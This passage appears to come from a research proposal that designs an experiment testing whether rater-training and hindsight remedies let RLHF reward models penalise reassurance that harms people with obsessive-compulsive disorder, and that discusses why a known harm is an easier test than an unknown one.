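Suppose the gap is −0.4 for the control group, 0.8 for the teaching group and 0.2 for the hindsight group. Hindsight has restored half of the penalty, and the reward model predicts that the reassuring answer will win 45% of comparisons, down from 60% in the control group.

A remedy would fail if its gap for the obsessive messages was not reliably above zero. It would also fail if the gap rose just as much for ordinary worries, because the reward model would have learned to penalize comfort in general. Training several reward models on different samples of each group's raters would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

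If the control group's reward model already penalised the harm, either the raters' unease or the language model's own knowledge would have been enough to produce the penalty, and there would be less reason to worry about missing concepts. If even the teaching group's reward model did not penalise the harm, the raters might have understood it and still preferred reassurance, and the experiment could not rank the remedies.

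Modern language models were trained on text about obsessive-compulsive disorder, which gives the hindsight and principles groups an advantage they would not have with an unknown harm. A second version could use advice about a boss who keeps touching his secretary, with a model trained only on text from before 1975 as rater, simulator and judge. ProgressGym's models would be unsuitable because they are built on Llama 3, which was trained on modern text. The researchers would also have to check that the older text did not already contain the concept of sexual harassment, as some of it might if Berenstain is right about women of colour.

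### Why a known harm is an easier test

A remedy that passed this experiment could still miss harms that nobody has described, because the experiment can only use harms that somebody eventually discovered. That leaves out whatever is hardest to find. The researchers also know which messages to write. With an unknown harm, the relevant conversations might be scattered among millions of others, and a developer would not know whether to look at single answers or at a year of them.

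Developers would also lack an answer key. In the experiment, specialists can confirm that an objection to reassurance is correct and an objection to ordinary comfort is not. A developer facing a new complaint has to learn from consequences whether it is correct, which may take years. The researchers could make the test more realistic by using several harms and adding pairs of answers that differ in odd but harmless ways. The team running the remedies would not know which pairs were harmless, and its objections to those pairs would show how often each method raises a false alarm.

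Failure would be easier to interpret than success. If a remedy cannot restore a penalty for a harm that specialists understand, even with messages written to display that harm, a developer has little reason to rely on the remedy for harms no one has noticed yet.
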